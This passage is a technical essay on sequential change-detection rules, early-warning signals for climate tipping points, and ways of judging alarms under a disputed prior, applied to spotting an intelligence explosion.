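Each tenfold cut in false alarms adds about five steps of delay. False alarms are rarer than the thresholds imply because p usually overshoots the threshold instead of hitting it exactly.

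The guarantee holds only for someone who accepts the assumed hazard. In the monthly example, six high readings would make a person 97% sure of the change if they put the hazard at 2% a year, but only 77% sure if they put it at 0.2%.

Like Laplace's rule, Shiryaev's assumes that the change is certain to come at some point. If the readings carry almost no information, the rule sounds the alarm once enough time has passed for the prior alone to make it probable enough that the change has happened. With a hazard of 2% a year and α at 5%, that takes 149 years if there is no evidence at all.

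### CUSUM and the mean time to a false alarm

Someone who distrusts every available hazard rate can treat the change point as a fixed but unknown number. There is then no single probability of a false alarm, because it depends on when the change comes. Any rule that eventually sounds an alarm on ordinary data will probably be right if the change comes next month, and almost certainly wrong if it comes in ten thousand years. Shiryaev's false-alarm probability is an average over all possible change points, weighted by a prior, so it can't be calculated without one.

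*Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) gave the first theory that needs no prior. It replaces the probability of a false alarm with the mean time to a false alarm, which is the average time before the rule sounds an alarm if no change ever comes. It measures delay in the worst case, under the least favourable change point and readings before it. The aim is to minimise this delay while keeping the mean time to a false alarm at or above a chosen length.

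A rule that the statistician E. S. Page had proposed in 1954 for its practicality turned out to do this. The rule is called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". It keeps a running total W, which starts at zero, and updates it with each reading:

new W = max(0, old W + ln(likelihood ratio of the reading))

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold b. The logarithms are negative on average before the change, so W keeps falling back to zero, and positive on average afterward, so W climbs. Without the floor at zero, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total that the evidence for a real change would first have to cancel. Lorden showed that CUSUM approaches the best possible performance as the required mean time to a false alarm grows, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion.

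The threshold b is easy to set because the mean time to a false alarm is at least e^b readings, a standard result given in the survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026). An observer with monthly data who wants this mean time to be at least 20 years, or 240 readings, can set b = ln 240, or about 5.5.

In the monthly example, a high reading adds 1.61 to the total and an ordinary one subtracts 0.59. Four high readings in a row bring the total to 6.4, so CUSUM raises an alarm in the fourth month. The typical delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average gain per reading after the change, which is 0.51 here, giving about 11 months. Raising the guaranteed minimum for the mean time to a false alarm from 20 years to 200 would raise the threshold to 7.8 and the delay to about 15 months. The actual mean under the 20-year guarantee is roughly 130 years, because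 with readings this coarse the total usually overshoots the threshold.

Halme and Koivunen describe a variant of the same recursion, due to Vincent Poor, for when a change sets off a cascade and each further step of delay multiplies the damage. The variant adds a small constant to the total at every step. If the damage grew by 10% a month, the constant would be ln 1.1, or about 0.1. Compounding damage seems to describe a self-reinforcing process better than damage that rises by the same amount each month.

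### What a mean time leaves open

A rule with a mean time to false alarm of 20 years can raise one much sooner. For the common rules, if readings are independent and no change comes, the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016), a study of heart-attack patients, uses this to convert between the mean time and the chance of a false alarm within a given period. With a mean of 180 measurements, the chance of a false alarm within the first 60 is 1 − e^(−60/180), or 28%. By the same formula, a rule with a mean of 20 years has a 39% chance of a false alarm within ten years and a 63% chance within twenty.

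An arbitrary rule can raise false alarms much earlier than its mean time to a false alarm suggests. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of a rule that tosses a coin and sounds the alarm at step 1 on heads and at step 7 on tails. Its mean time to a false alarm is 4 steps, yet half of its alarms come at step 1. For CUSUM and its relatives, however, a guaranteed mean of b readings ensures that the chance of a false alarm within the first t readings is at most t/b. The monthly observer's risk in the first year is therefore at most 12/240, or 5%.

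Some rules offer a stronger guarantee, such as a 95% chance of never sounding a false alarm, however long the watch lasts. But some of these rules raise the threshold as time passes, and Halme and Koivunen point out that the delay can then be very long if the change comes late. A compromise is to fix the length of the watch. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) studies rules of this kind, for which the probability of a false alarm before the end date is well defined without any prior. This may suit, for example, a government agency that has to commit to a ten-year monitoring programme.

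### Letting the hazard shrink to zero

The versions with and without a prior meet in a third rule. Take Shiryaev's odds that the change has occurred and divide them by the hazard ρ. The result, R, follows its own recursion:

new R = (1 + old R) × likelihood ratio ÷ (1 − ρ)

Now let ρ shrink towards zero. The last factor disappears, leaving

new R = (1 + old R) × likelihood ratio

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which corresponds to a prior that treats every future moment as equally likely. That prior is not a probability distribution, because infinitely many equal shares can't add up to 1. In *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, Pollak derived a rule for Lorden's kind of problem as such a limit of Bayesian rules.

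The guarantee has a neat explanation. If no change comes, R grows by exactly 1 per reading on average. An alarm at R = 240 therefore can't come, on average, before 240 readings have gone by. Here are the three rules side by side for the monthly example, at a hazard of 2% a year for Shiryaev's:

| High readings in a row | Shiryaev's probability | CUSUM total | Shiryaev–Roberts R |
|---|---|---|---|
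| 1 | 0.8% | 1.6 | 5 |
| 2 | 5% | 3.2 | 30 |
| 3 | 21% | 4.8 | 155 |
| 4 | 57% | 6.4 | 780 |
| 5 | 87% | 8.0 | 3,905 |
| 6 | 97% | 9.7 | 19,530 |
| Alarm threshold | 95% | 5.5 | 240 |

R adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible change point so far, while CUSUM in effect keeps only the largest. Halme and Koivunen compared the rules in simulations, with every threshold set so that the mean time to a false alarm was 1,000 steps. CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, which occurs when the change comes at the start. For many later change points, the Shiryaev–Roberts and Shiryaev rules detected the change faster.

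### A guarantee without a base rate

CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule can therefore limit false alarms without a base rate, which no method in the earlier sections could do. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is imminent and someone who thinks it impossible can agree that a detector's mean time to a false alarm is at least 20 years, provided they agree on what ordinary data look like. They can check this by running the detector on simulated ordinary data.

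But the guarantee describes the rule, and someone who hears the alarm wants to know whether this alarm is true. That still depends on the hazard. Suppose CUSUM sounds in the fourth month, after four high readings:

| Hazard per year | Probability that the change has occurred |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12% |
| 2% | 57% |
| 20% | 94% |

The readings, the rule and its guarantee are the same in every row.

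Restarting the rule after each false alarm leads to the same difficulty. Suppose false alarms come once every 20 years on average. If the hazard is 2% a year, the average wait for the change is 50 years, so the observer will get about 2.5 false alarms before the true one, and 71% of alarms will be false. If the hazard is 0.2% a year, there will be about 25 false alarms before the true one, and 96% will be false. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky discuss this repeated setting for computer security, where it can be worth tolerating many false alarms to quickly detect an attack that comes far in the future. They report that the Shiryaev–Roberts rule has the shortest delay in this setting. A network administrator can investigate each false alarm and carry on, which may be harder for an institution that has told the public an intelligence explosion is under way.

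If an observer publishes R, readers can supply the missing hazard rate themselves. When the hazard is small, the odds that the change has occurred are roughly R multiplied by the hazard per reading. Four high readings give R = 780. At a hazard of 0.17% a month, the odds are about 1.3 to 1, which is the 57% probability in the table.

### When nobody knows the distributions

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the readings behave before the change and has at least a model of how they behave after it. Veeravalli and Banerjee consider the first assumption often reasonable, since a rare change leaves plenty of time to study normal conditions. *Sequential Change Detection Under Markov Setup With Unknown Prechange And Postchange Distributions* (2025) describes tests that use data from before the change, called a training sequence, to characterize normal conditions.

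For AI progress, it is much less safe to assume that the normal condition is known. Records of most indicators are short, and the normal condition is itself rapid growth, so the observer has to model a trend before looking for a departure from it. *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021), a study of industrial control charts, found that smaller baseline samples make very early false alarms more likely. Wider alarm limits reduce these false alarms but slow detection.

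The guarantee can fail completely if the baseline is wrong. In the monthly example, suppose ordinary conditions produce high readings 30% of the time, not the assumed 10%. The CUSUM total then tends to rise even when nothing has changed, and the average time to a false alarm falls from 130 years to roughly three.

Statisticians have better answers for an unknown distribution after the change. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) points out that this is the usual situation, because the new distribution depends on what causes the change. Three approaches are common:

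- The generalized likelihood ratio uses whichever possible change best fits the data so far.
- A mixture averages the likelihood ratio over many possible changes, weighted by how plausible each one seems.
- A plug-in method estimates the new distribution from recent readings and puts the estimate into the CUSUM recursion.

When false alarms must be very rare and only one quantity is unknown, the first two are nearly as fast as a rule designed for the exact new distribution. The delay grows with the number of unknowns. Halme and Koivunen give a lower limit on the delay that is proportional to ln γ when the new distribution is known, where γ is the required mean time to a false alarm. With K unknown quantities, (K/2) × ln ln γ is added to ln γ. For the monthly observer, ln γ is 5.5. With ten indicators that might each shift by an unknown amount, the extra term is about 8.5, which would more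 than double the delay. The formula is exact only for very large γ, but it suggests that adding indicators without knowing how each would respond may slow detection.

A more flexible rule also responds to more harmless changes. The readings could shift because an AI company starts using a new benchmark or a chip shortage ends. The rule detects only that the readings no longer fit the old distribution, so somebody still has to find out why.

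If both distributions are unknown, the method in Saha and Ramdas (2026), *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, still limits false alarms. It measures the evidence against every distribution that could have produced the whole record without a change, and raises an alarm only when the evidence against all of them is strong. The measure is an "e-process", which works like the winnings of a gambler who bets against a distribution. If that distribution is the true one, the gambler can't expect to profit, so large winnings are evidence against it. Halme and Koivunen's survey lists e-processes among the most general replacements for the likelihood ratio. It also mentions methods that compare new readings directly with a stored sample of old ones, and robust methods, which detect changes somewhat more slowly but are little affected by small errors in the model.

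Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, fixed an acceptable delay in detecting a particular change and made false alarms as rare as possible, rather than fixing the rate of false alarms and minimizing the delay. This may suit a one-off transition, since a government may know better how many months it needs to respond than how many false alarms it can tolerate.

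Saha and Ramdas's method cannot detect a change that comes before the first reading, and no better statistics could, because the record then contains only data from after the change and looks exactly like a record with no change. For example, an observer who began tracking the speed of AI research after it had accelerated would mistake the faster pace for the normal one. The method works well only if the change comes late enough to leave a long baseline.

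## Hit and false-alarm rates for an event never observed

For a one-off transition, the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate are missing as well as the base rate. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio of an alarm. Most of the examples so far use the drug test's ratio of 19. Nobody can test a detector on known intelligence explosions, so its hit rate has to be estimated another way.

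The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate because there have been many quiet periods, but they constrain it only loosely. Suppose a detector has run for 20 quiet years without an alarm. If its false-alarm rate were 14% a year, it would still have about a 5% chance of that record, so the record only rules out rates well above 14%. With a hit rate of 95%, the likelihood ratio could be as low as 7. Setting the threshold just above the highest past reading also guarantees a clean record, however poor the indicator. And if the transition was already on its way during the "quiet" years, an alarm in those years would have been a hit.

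Researchers who study sudden collapses in ecosystems and the climate have faced the same difficulty. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, calls human-caused climate tipping a "zero-shot" prediction problem because, unlike earthquakes and market crashes, it has no earlier events on which to validate a method.

### Simulating the missing cases

Many of the warning signs in this field rely on critical slowing down, which can be pictured as a ball in a bowl that is slowly getting shallower. After each nudge the ball takes longer to roll back, so its successive positions become more alike (autocorrelation rises) and it strays further from the centre (variance rises). Eventually the resting place disappears, in what mathematicians call a saddle-node bifurcation, and the ball rolls away.

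Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, found a way to estimate how often such signs mislead when there is only one record to work with:

1. Fit two models to the record. In the stable model, dX = r(θ − X)dt + σdB, the quantity X is pulled back towards its equilibrium θ with constant strength r, while the last term adds random noise. In the other model, the pull weakens steadily as a collapse approaches.
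2. Simulate 500 artificial records from each fitted model.
3. Calculate the warning sign for all 1,000 records.
4. Choose an alarm threshold. The share of the 500 weakening records that set off the alarm is the hit rate, and the share of the 500 stable records that do so is the false-alarm rate. Moving the threshold traces out a ROC curve.

They compared three warning signs, which were rising variance, rising autocorrelation and the likelihood method. The likelihood method measures how much better the weakening model fits a record than the stable model does. They tried all three on a simulated population in an increasingly toxic environment (40 readings), a laboratory population of water fleas on its way to a crash (16 readings), and an Antarctic ice-core record of a past glaciation (121 readings). The table gives their error rates for variance and the likelihood method. Its last column adds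 the effect of an alarm on a prior of 2%, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms.

| Record | Warning sign | Hit rate at 5% false alarms | False-alarm rate at 90% hits | Posterior from a 2% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | Variance | 25% | 49% | 9% |
| | Likelihood | 61% | 55% | 20% |
| Water fleas | Variance | 5.0% | 81% | 2% |
| | Likelihood | 34% | 35% | 12% |
| Ice core | Variance | 5.4% | 93% | 2% |
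| | Likelihood | 100% | 0% | 29% |

In the two real records, an alarm from rising variance is almost worthless because it is about as likely in a stable system as in one approaching collapse. The likelihood method usually does much better, but in the simulated population, variance gives slightly fewer false alarms when both methods are set to catch 90% of collapses.

### What the simulated rates leave out

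These figures measure how well a warning sign distinguishes one fitted model from another. The perfect result for the ice core means that 121 readings are enough to separate the two models, not that the climate followed either of them. Boettiger and Hastings call their analysis a "best-case scenario" because they assumed that any collapse would be a saddle-node bifurcation.

That assumption can fail, causing either missed collapses or false alarms. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, review a model in which the variance of a prey population falls before the population collapses, and another in which variance and autocorrelation rise although the population only changes smoothly. They also class the water-flea experiment as a smooth decline to extinction, a different kind of transition from the one in the fitted model. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically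 false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show warning signs but never have a critical transition. Missed collapses may be harder to guard against. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, point out that predicting a collapse requires detailed knowledge of its mathematical structure, which people often gain only after it has happened.

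A little doubt about the models does a lot of damage to a strong alarm. Suppose a detector has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0% in simulation. You think there is a 10% chance that the models are wrong, and that in that case the alarm would sound 30% of the time whether or not the transition was coming. Averaging over the two possibilities gives these rates:

| Chance that the models are wrong | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a 2% prior |
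|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | Unlimited | 100% |
| 10% | 93% | 3% | 31 | 39% |
| 50% | 65% | 15% | 4.3 | 8% |

Simulating a million records instead of 500 would make the first row more precise but would not change the other two. For an intelligence explosion, the 50% row is probably optimistic. The simulation would need one model of AI progress that ends in an explosion and another that doesn't, and people disagree about what either should include.

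### Testing only on systems that collapsed

Researchers can also test a warning sign on past transitions. *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* (Lenton, Livina and colleagues, 2012) compared methods on three climate records from the end of the last ice age and three models of a collapsing Atlantic circulation. All six ended in a transition, so such a test can show whether a sign appears beforehand, but it has no cases without a transition in which to count false alarms.

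There is a less obvious problem too. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated a population that was not deteriorating at all. Births and deaths were random, and conditions stayed constant. Below a certain size the population would die out, but above it there was a steady pull back to equilibrium. In 266 runs the population nevertheless collapsed by bad luck. (Boettiger and Hastings give the total number of runs as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another. The larger number fits their statement that about 1% of runs collapsed.)

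Many of the 266 runs showed rising variance and autocorrelation just before the collapse, although a warning sign of deterioration should have been absent from all of them. A population can cross the threshold against the pull only if an unlucky series of steps makes it fall quickly. During the fall, each reading is close to the last one and far from the average, so both measures rise. In a historical record, such a collapse would look like a success for the warning sign.

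Most populations that show the sign are about to recover, even though it can also come before a collapse. Suppose, with invented percentages, that the sign appears in 60% of the 266 runs that collapsed and in 20% of the other 19,734. Someone who studied only the collapses would report a hit rate of 60%, but watching all 20,000 populations would produce about 160 correct alarms and 3,947 false ones, so 96% of the alarms would be false.

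The fallacy gets its name from the courts. In a case that reached the California Supreme Court in 1968, an expert had put the chance that a random person would match the culprit's description at less than 1 in 12 million. The lower courts convicted a man who matched, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision. The chance that a matching person is innocent can be large even when the chance that an innocent person matches is small, because a city of millions may contain several matches. People make the same mistake when they confuse a false-alarm rate with a false-alarm share.

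The likelihood method did not make this error in any of the 266 runs, although Boettiger and Hastings warn that it may not be immune. They recommend experiments with many replicates, which are possible with water fleas, to compare populations pushed towards collapse with populations left alone.

When events recur, people can count hits and false alarms. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial markets, found that variability rose before every known crash it examined, and that seven other strong rises led to no crash. An investor with a list of both can at least work out what false alarms cost.

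### Dating the collapse of an Atlantic current

The most prominent attempt to forecast an unobserved transition from its warning signs concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north near the surface and returns colder water south at depth. Evidence from the distant past suggests that it can switch abruptly between a strong and a weak state, but nobody has recorded a collapse with instruments, and continuous monitoring began only in 2004.

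In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) used sea-surface temperatures in part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in for the circulation's strength. They subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. The variance and autocorrelation of the resulting series had been above their natural range since about 1970. The authors then fitted a saddle-node model in which the system has moved steadily towards its threshold since 1924. Extending that trend, they estimated that the system would reach the threshold in 2065, with a 95% confidence interval from 2037 to 2109. In a preprint three months earlier, they had estimated 2057, with an interval from 2034 to 2128.

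The interval comes from 1,000 records simulated from the fitted model, so it has the same weakness as a simulated ROC curve. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledge that the true uncertainty is larger if other mechanisms are involved. The estimate and interval also depend on data preparation. Subtracting the global average once instead of twice moves the estimate to 2123 and the interval to 2075–2288.

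Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, ran the dating method on 10,000 simulated records from a system that could not collapse, and it produced a date every time. The false-alarm rate of the whole forecast may still be below 100%, because Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen first tested whether variance and autocorrelation had risen. But the rise in variance is partly an artefact. Early measurements are sparse, and the method used to fill the gaps smooths the early record, so temperatures seem to become more variable as coverage improves.

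With other temperature datasets and other stand-ins for the circulation, Ben-Yami and colleagues got collapse dates from the 2000s to beyond 4700, and sometimes no collapse at all. They consider the method uninformative about timing. After allowing for the problems in the data, however, they still find significant evidence that the circulation has become less stable, which is a claim about the past and requires far fewer assumptions than predicting a date.

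The hit rate affects how much a loss of stability should raise someone's probability of a collapse, and simulations give conflicting evidence about it. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found warning signs up to 250 years before a collapse in a complex climate model, though only after about 550 years of monitoring. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning*, used a much simpler model, which let them compare 50,000 runs that collapsed with 50,000 that didn't, all with the same increase in fresh water. At 200 years before the collapse, variance and autocorrelation were no better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

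Zhang and colleagues then trained a neural network to tell the two groups apart, which worked considerably better. It was less accurate when fresh water arrived faster than in its training runs, until they trained it on those cases too. The network was trained on equal numbers of collapses and non-collapses, so its output is effectively a posterior from a 50% prior. In one of the faster scenarios only 21% of runs collapsed, so an output of 80% there would mean a probability of about 52% if the network were otherwise perfectly calibrated.

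It is also unclear which simulated world is closest to the real one. Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, found no complete collapse in any of 34 climate models, even under extreme conditions. But *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports that the models match the observed loss of stability only at warming beyond the goal of the Paris Agreement, which suggests that they overstate the current's stability.

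In August 2026 a simulation also cast doubt on the assumption that the AMOC approaches a threshold slowly. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, raised carbon dioxide at different speeds in one climate model. The circulation collapsed after about 2°C of warming when carbon dioxide rose by 2.5 parts per million a year, close to the present rate, but at 0.5 parts per million a year it was still stable at 5.5°C. If the real circulation behaves like this, there is no fixed threshold to extrapolate to, and warning signs that depend on a slow approach may come too late.

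Some forecasters still give dates. *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) applies a machine-learning method to sea-surface temperature and salinity, and puts the transition before mid-century, earlier than either of the 2023 estimates. The 2023 and 2026 forecasts all rely on sea-surface temperatures, so they are not independent evidence that a collapse is coming this century.

Lohmann describes a catch-22 with general warning signs. They are appealing because they don't require an accurate model of the system, but they don't show whether a full collapse, a partial collapse or a minor reorganisation is coming. Determining that requires an accurate model.

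### Asking experts for the missing rates

If no model is good enough, experts can supply the two rates directly. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method called conditional trees for finding questions worth asking. An expert starts from a distant outcome, such as a catastrophe caused by AI, and names an earlier event that would greatly change its probability. The expert then estimates how likely the outcome is if the earlier event happens and if it doesn't. Repeating this on each branch produces a tree.

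Three answers are enough to recover everything the alarm calculation needs. Suppose an expert gives a certain sign a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, the expert would put the probability of an intelligence explosion by 2040 at 30%, and otherwise at 5%. Among 1,000 imaginary futures, this means:

| | Explosion | No explosion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign appears | 60 | 140 | 200 |
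| Sign does not appear | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 10%. The hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 140/900, or 16%, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.9. Many people find it easier to say what they would believe after seeing a sign than to estimate how often the sign would appear before an explosion.

The ratio is useful to other people only if the expert understands what leads to the transition and is reporting more than a general feeling of alarm. Part of this is testable, because if an expert gives 50 such signs a 20% chance each, about ten should appear. But when an explosion is unlikely, a sign's overall frequency is close to its false-alarm rate (20% and 16% in the example above), so the test mostly checks the false-alarm rate. An expert could predict very well which signs will appear and still be wrong about which of them lead to an explosion.

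Experts also tend to give modest likelihood ratios for questions that will be settled soon. Even one of the best questions from the institute's 2023 collaboration would, on average, have narrowed the gap between the two groups only slightly. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 3.9 raises a 2% prior to about 7%.

### Smaller events that recur

Some transitions may have smaller precursors that people can observe more than once, and a precursor can serve as the alarm. If the transition cannot happen without a certain step, and that step always comes early enough to be useful, the hit rate is 100% by definition. The false-alarm rate is the share of periods without a transition in which the step still occurred. Suppose the step has occurred in two of the 14 five-year periods since 1956, with no transition afterwards. The false-alarm rate is then about 14% and the likelihood ratio is 7. At a hazard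 of 2% a year, the next occurrence would raise the five-year probability of a transition from 9.6% to about 43%.

That calculation depends mostly on the claim that the transition cannot take another route. If it did so half the time, the hit rate would be 50% and the ratio 3.5. The mistake could not be detected from the quiet record.

Few proposed precursors have been around long enough for such a count. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes one found in a detailed ocean simulation. As the Atlantic circulation weakened, the Gulf Stream near Cape Hatteras drifted north, then jumped 219 kilometres within two years. The circulation collapsed a few decades later. Satellites have recorded a real northward drift since 1993, which makes the finding worth following up. But one jump before one simulated collapse is a single trial.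 Laplace's rule would put the hit rate at two in three, and even that assumes the real ocean works like the simulated one.

Researchers can also test a detector on small events. Lohmann recommends looking for recent regional transitions in the ocean, such as a change in how deep the water sinks in the Greenland Sea, and checking whether warning signs preceded them. The test should include regions where nothing happened, or it will repeat the error of studying only collapses.

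A detector's success on small transitions carries over to a large one only if both arise in the same way and the detector responds to both. A tested physical theory connects small asteroid impacts to large ones, but no such theory connects an ordinary speed-up in AI research to an intelligence explosion. A detector might catch every past speed-up caused by better chips or larger budgets and still miss one in which AI systems improve their successors, if that process affects other indicators first. It might also give a false alarm whenever a new chip is released.

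## Judging an alarm when people disagree about the prior

Two observers may agree that an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 19 and still disagree about whether to believe it, because they start from different priors. They can often make progress without agreeing on a prior, but every method for doing so requires them to settle something else.

### Working backwards from the conclusion

Instead of choosing a prior and calculating the posterior, an observer can choose a posterior and calculate the prior needed to reach it:

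prior odds = posterior odds ÷ likelihood ratio

Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, trace this method to I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1950. For an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 19, it gives these priors:

| Probability wanted after the alarm | Prior needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 95% | 50% |

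The two observers don't need to agree on an exact prior to decide whether the alarm is more likely true than false, because each only has to judge whether the prior is above or below 5%. For an alarm to bring someone to even odds, its likelihood ratio must be 3 if their prior is 25%, 99 if it is 1%, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

The last row of the table is relevant to how scientists interpret p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, so it resembles a false-alarm rate. Many scientists mistakenly think that a p-value of 5% means a 5% chance that the finding is false. Held and colleagues calculate that for this to be true, the prior probability of a real effect must be at least 72%, even on the most lenient of the four calculations they compare.

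Good's example was extrasensory perception, where believers and sceptics were unlikely to agree on a prior. Someone without it has a one in ten chance of guessing a random digit, so n correct guesses in a row have a likelihood ratio of 10^n. After three correct guesses, anyone whose prior odds were below 1 in 1,000 can still think that extrasensory perception probably doesn't exist, but after 20, those prior odds must have been below 1 in 10^20.

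Good also recommended imagining such results to find one's own prior. Suppose a sceptic says that even four independent alarms, each with a likelihood ratio of 19, would leave an intelligence explosion less likely than not. The sceptic's prior must then be below about 1 in 130,000. For an intelligence explosion, this method may work better than offering bets, because the answer doesn't depend on what money would be worth afterwards.

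Some statisticians object that reverse Bayes allows cheating, since a person can pick a conclusion and then adopt whatever prior produces it. Held and colleagues answer that the calculated prior must still be plausible given existing knowledge. This is a good safeguard in medicine, where earlier trials show how large an effect to expect. For a one-off transition, the existing knowledge consists of the reference classes and hazard rates that people already disagree about. Since 5% lies well inside their range, reverse Bayes turns the dispute into a yes-or-no question but doesn't answer it.

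### Keeping a range of priors

Observers can also keep every prior they consider reasonable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration, the sceptics started at a median of 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%. Those were probabilities of an AI catastrophe, but they can stand in for a similar disagreement about an intelligence explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set of priors to a committee. Each member holds one prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, and the committee's view is the whole set of results. With the drug test's error rates, the range changes like this:

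| Evidence | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.1% | 25% |
| Silence | 0.005% | 1.7% |
| One alarm | 2% | 86% |
| Two independent alarms | 27% | 99% |
| Three independent alarms | 87% | 99.96% |

After one alarm, one member of the committee thinks it is almost certainly false and another thinks it is probably true.

Members who disagree about the prior may still agree about what to do. If missing a real explosion is more than 53 times as bad as responding to a false alarm, every member should respond, including the one at 2%. If it is less than about a sixth as bad, nobody should. The disagreement affects the decision only between those two ratios, but that range is wide.

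The result also depends on where the range ends. A prior that runs from 0% to 100%, to express complete ignorance, still covers that whole range after any alarm, because the members at 0% and 100% don't move and the members in between still fill the gap. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Peter Walley, who wrote a standard book on imprecise probabilities, accepted that such priors are useless in practice and noted that slightly narrower ones can lead to reasonable results. Somebody then has to choose the endpoints, and people can dispute those as much as they dispute a single prior.

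A stranger problem, called dilation, is that evidence can widen the range whatever it turns out to be. The philosopher Roger White gives the example of a fair coin and a statement about which you know nothing. Someone who knows whether the statement is true writes either the statement or its denial on the heads side, whichever is true, and writes the other on the tails side. They then toss the coin without letting you see which side is which. Before the toss, your probability of heads is exactly 50%. If the coin lands with the statement showing, a committee member who is sure the statement is true becomes sure of heads, and one who is sure it is false becomes sure of tails, so the range for heads becomes 0% to 100%. The same happens if the denial comes up.

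Something similar could happen with an indicator of AI progress if nobody knew whether it meant faster or slower progress. If an AI company stopped publishing its research, one committee member might take this as a sign of a breakthrough and another as a sign that progress had stalled. Good proved in 1967 that free information is worth having, on average, for someone with a single prior, but dilation undermines that result for a committee.

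### Choosing with a range of probabilities

With a single probability, the usual rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. With a range, there may be no such option. Suppose a government hears one alarm and has three possible responses, with invented losses:

| Response | Loss if the alarm is false | Loss if it is true | Expected loss at 2% | Expected loss at 86% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
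| Carry on as before | 0 | 10 | 0.2 | 8.6 |
| Partial response | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Full response | 4 | 0 | 3.9 | 0.5 |

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares five rules for such cases. Applied to the government's choice, they give different answers:

| Rule | Which options it allows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin (Γ is the set of probabilities) | The one with the best worst case | Partial response |
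| Γ-maximax | The one with the best best case | Carry on |
| E-admissibility | Any that is best for at least one probability in the range | Carry on or full response |
| Maximality | Any, unless another option is better at every probability in the range | All three |
| Interval dominance | Any, unless its best case is worse than another option's worst case | All three |

The first two rules each pick a single option, but only by using just the most pessimistic or the most optimistic calculation. The other three take the full range of priors into account, but don't narrow the government's options to one. Troffaes found the same pattern with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads was between 28% and 70%. Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax each left one bet, and the other rules left three, four and five.

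The computer scientist Joe Halpern raised this problem when reviewing Davidson's report on AGI timelines. Halpern preferred to keep Davidson's priors separate instead of averaging them into 8%, because a single probability can be the same for a coin known to be fair and a coin nobody knows anything about. But Halpern also pointed out that the right decision rule is much less clear with a set of priors, and that the report didn't consider decisions at all.

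Halpern prefers to minimise weighted regret. Regret is how much worse an option is expected to do than the best alternative, according to one prior. In the government's case, carrying on has a regret of up to 8.1, the full response up to 3.7 and the partial response up to 2.8, so the partial response is the best choice if the priors have equal weight. If the government gave the concerned group's prior less than about a third of the weight of the sceptics', it would carry on. Minimising weighted regret is a sensible compromise between averaging the priors and preparing for the worst one, but people who couldn't agree on a prior may also disagree about the weights.

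### Guarding against the worst prior

An observer can also set a detector's threshold without a prior, by minimizing the largest expected loss that any prior could produce. At this minimax threshold, the miss rate times the loss from a miss equals the false-alarm rate times the loss from a false alarm, so the expected loss is the same whatever the prior. (Lorden's criterion for change detection similarly guards against the worst change point.) If both errors are equally bad, the drug test is already at this threshold, because both its error rates are 5%. But guarding against high priors leads to more errors when the prior is low. If the event has a prior of 0.1%, the test is wrong fifty times as often as a detector that never sounds, which is wrong only 0.1% of the time.

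The bias is easier to see when a miss is worse than a false alarm. Suppose it is 100 times as bad, and the evidence follows two bell curves as far apart as the drug test's. The minimax threshold produces a false alarm in about 30% of quiet periods. Someone with a prior of 28% would choose the same threshold. If the observer considers only priors from 0.1% to 25%, the worst case is 25%, so the method uses the concerned group's prior.

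### Separating ignorance from evidence against

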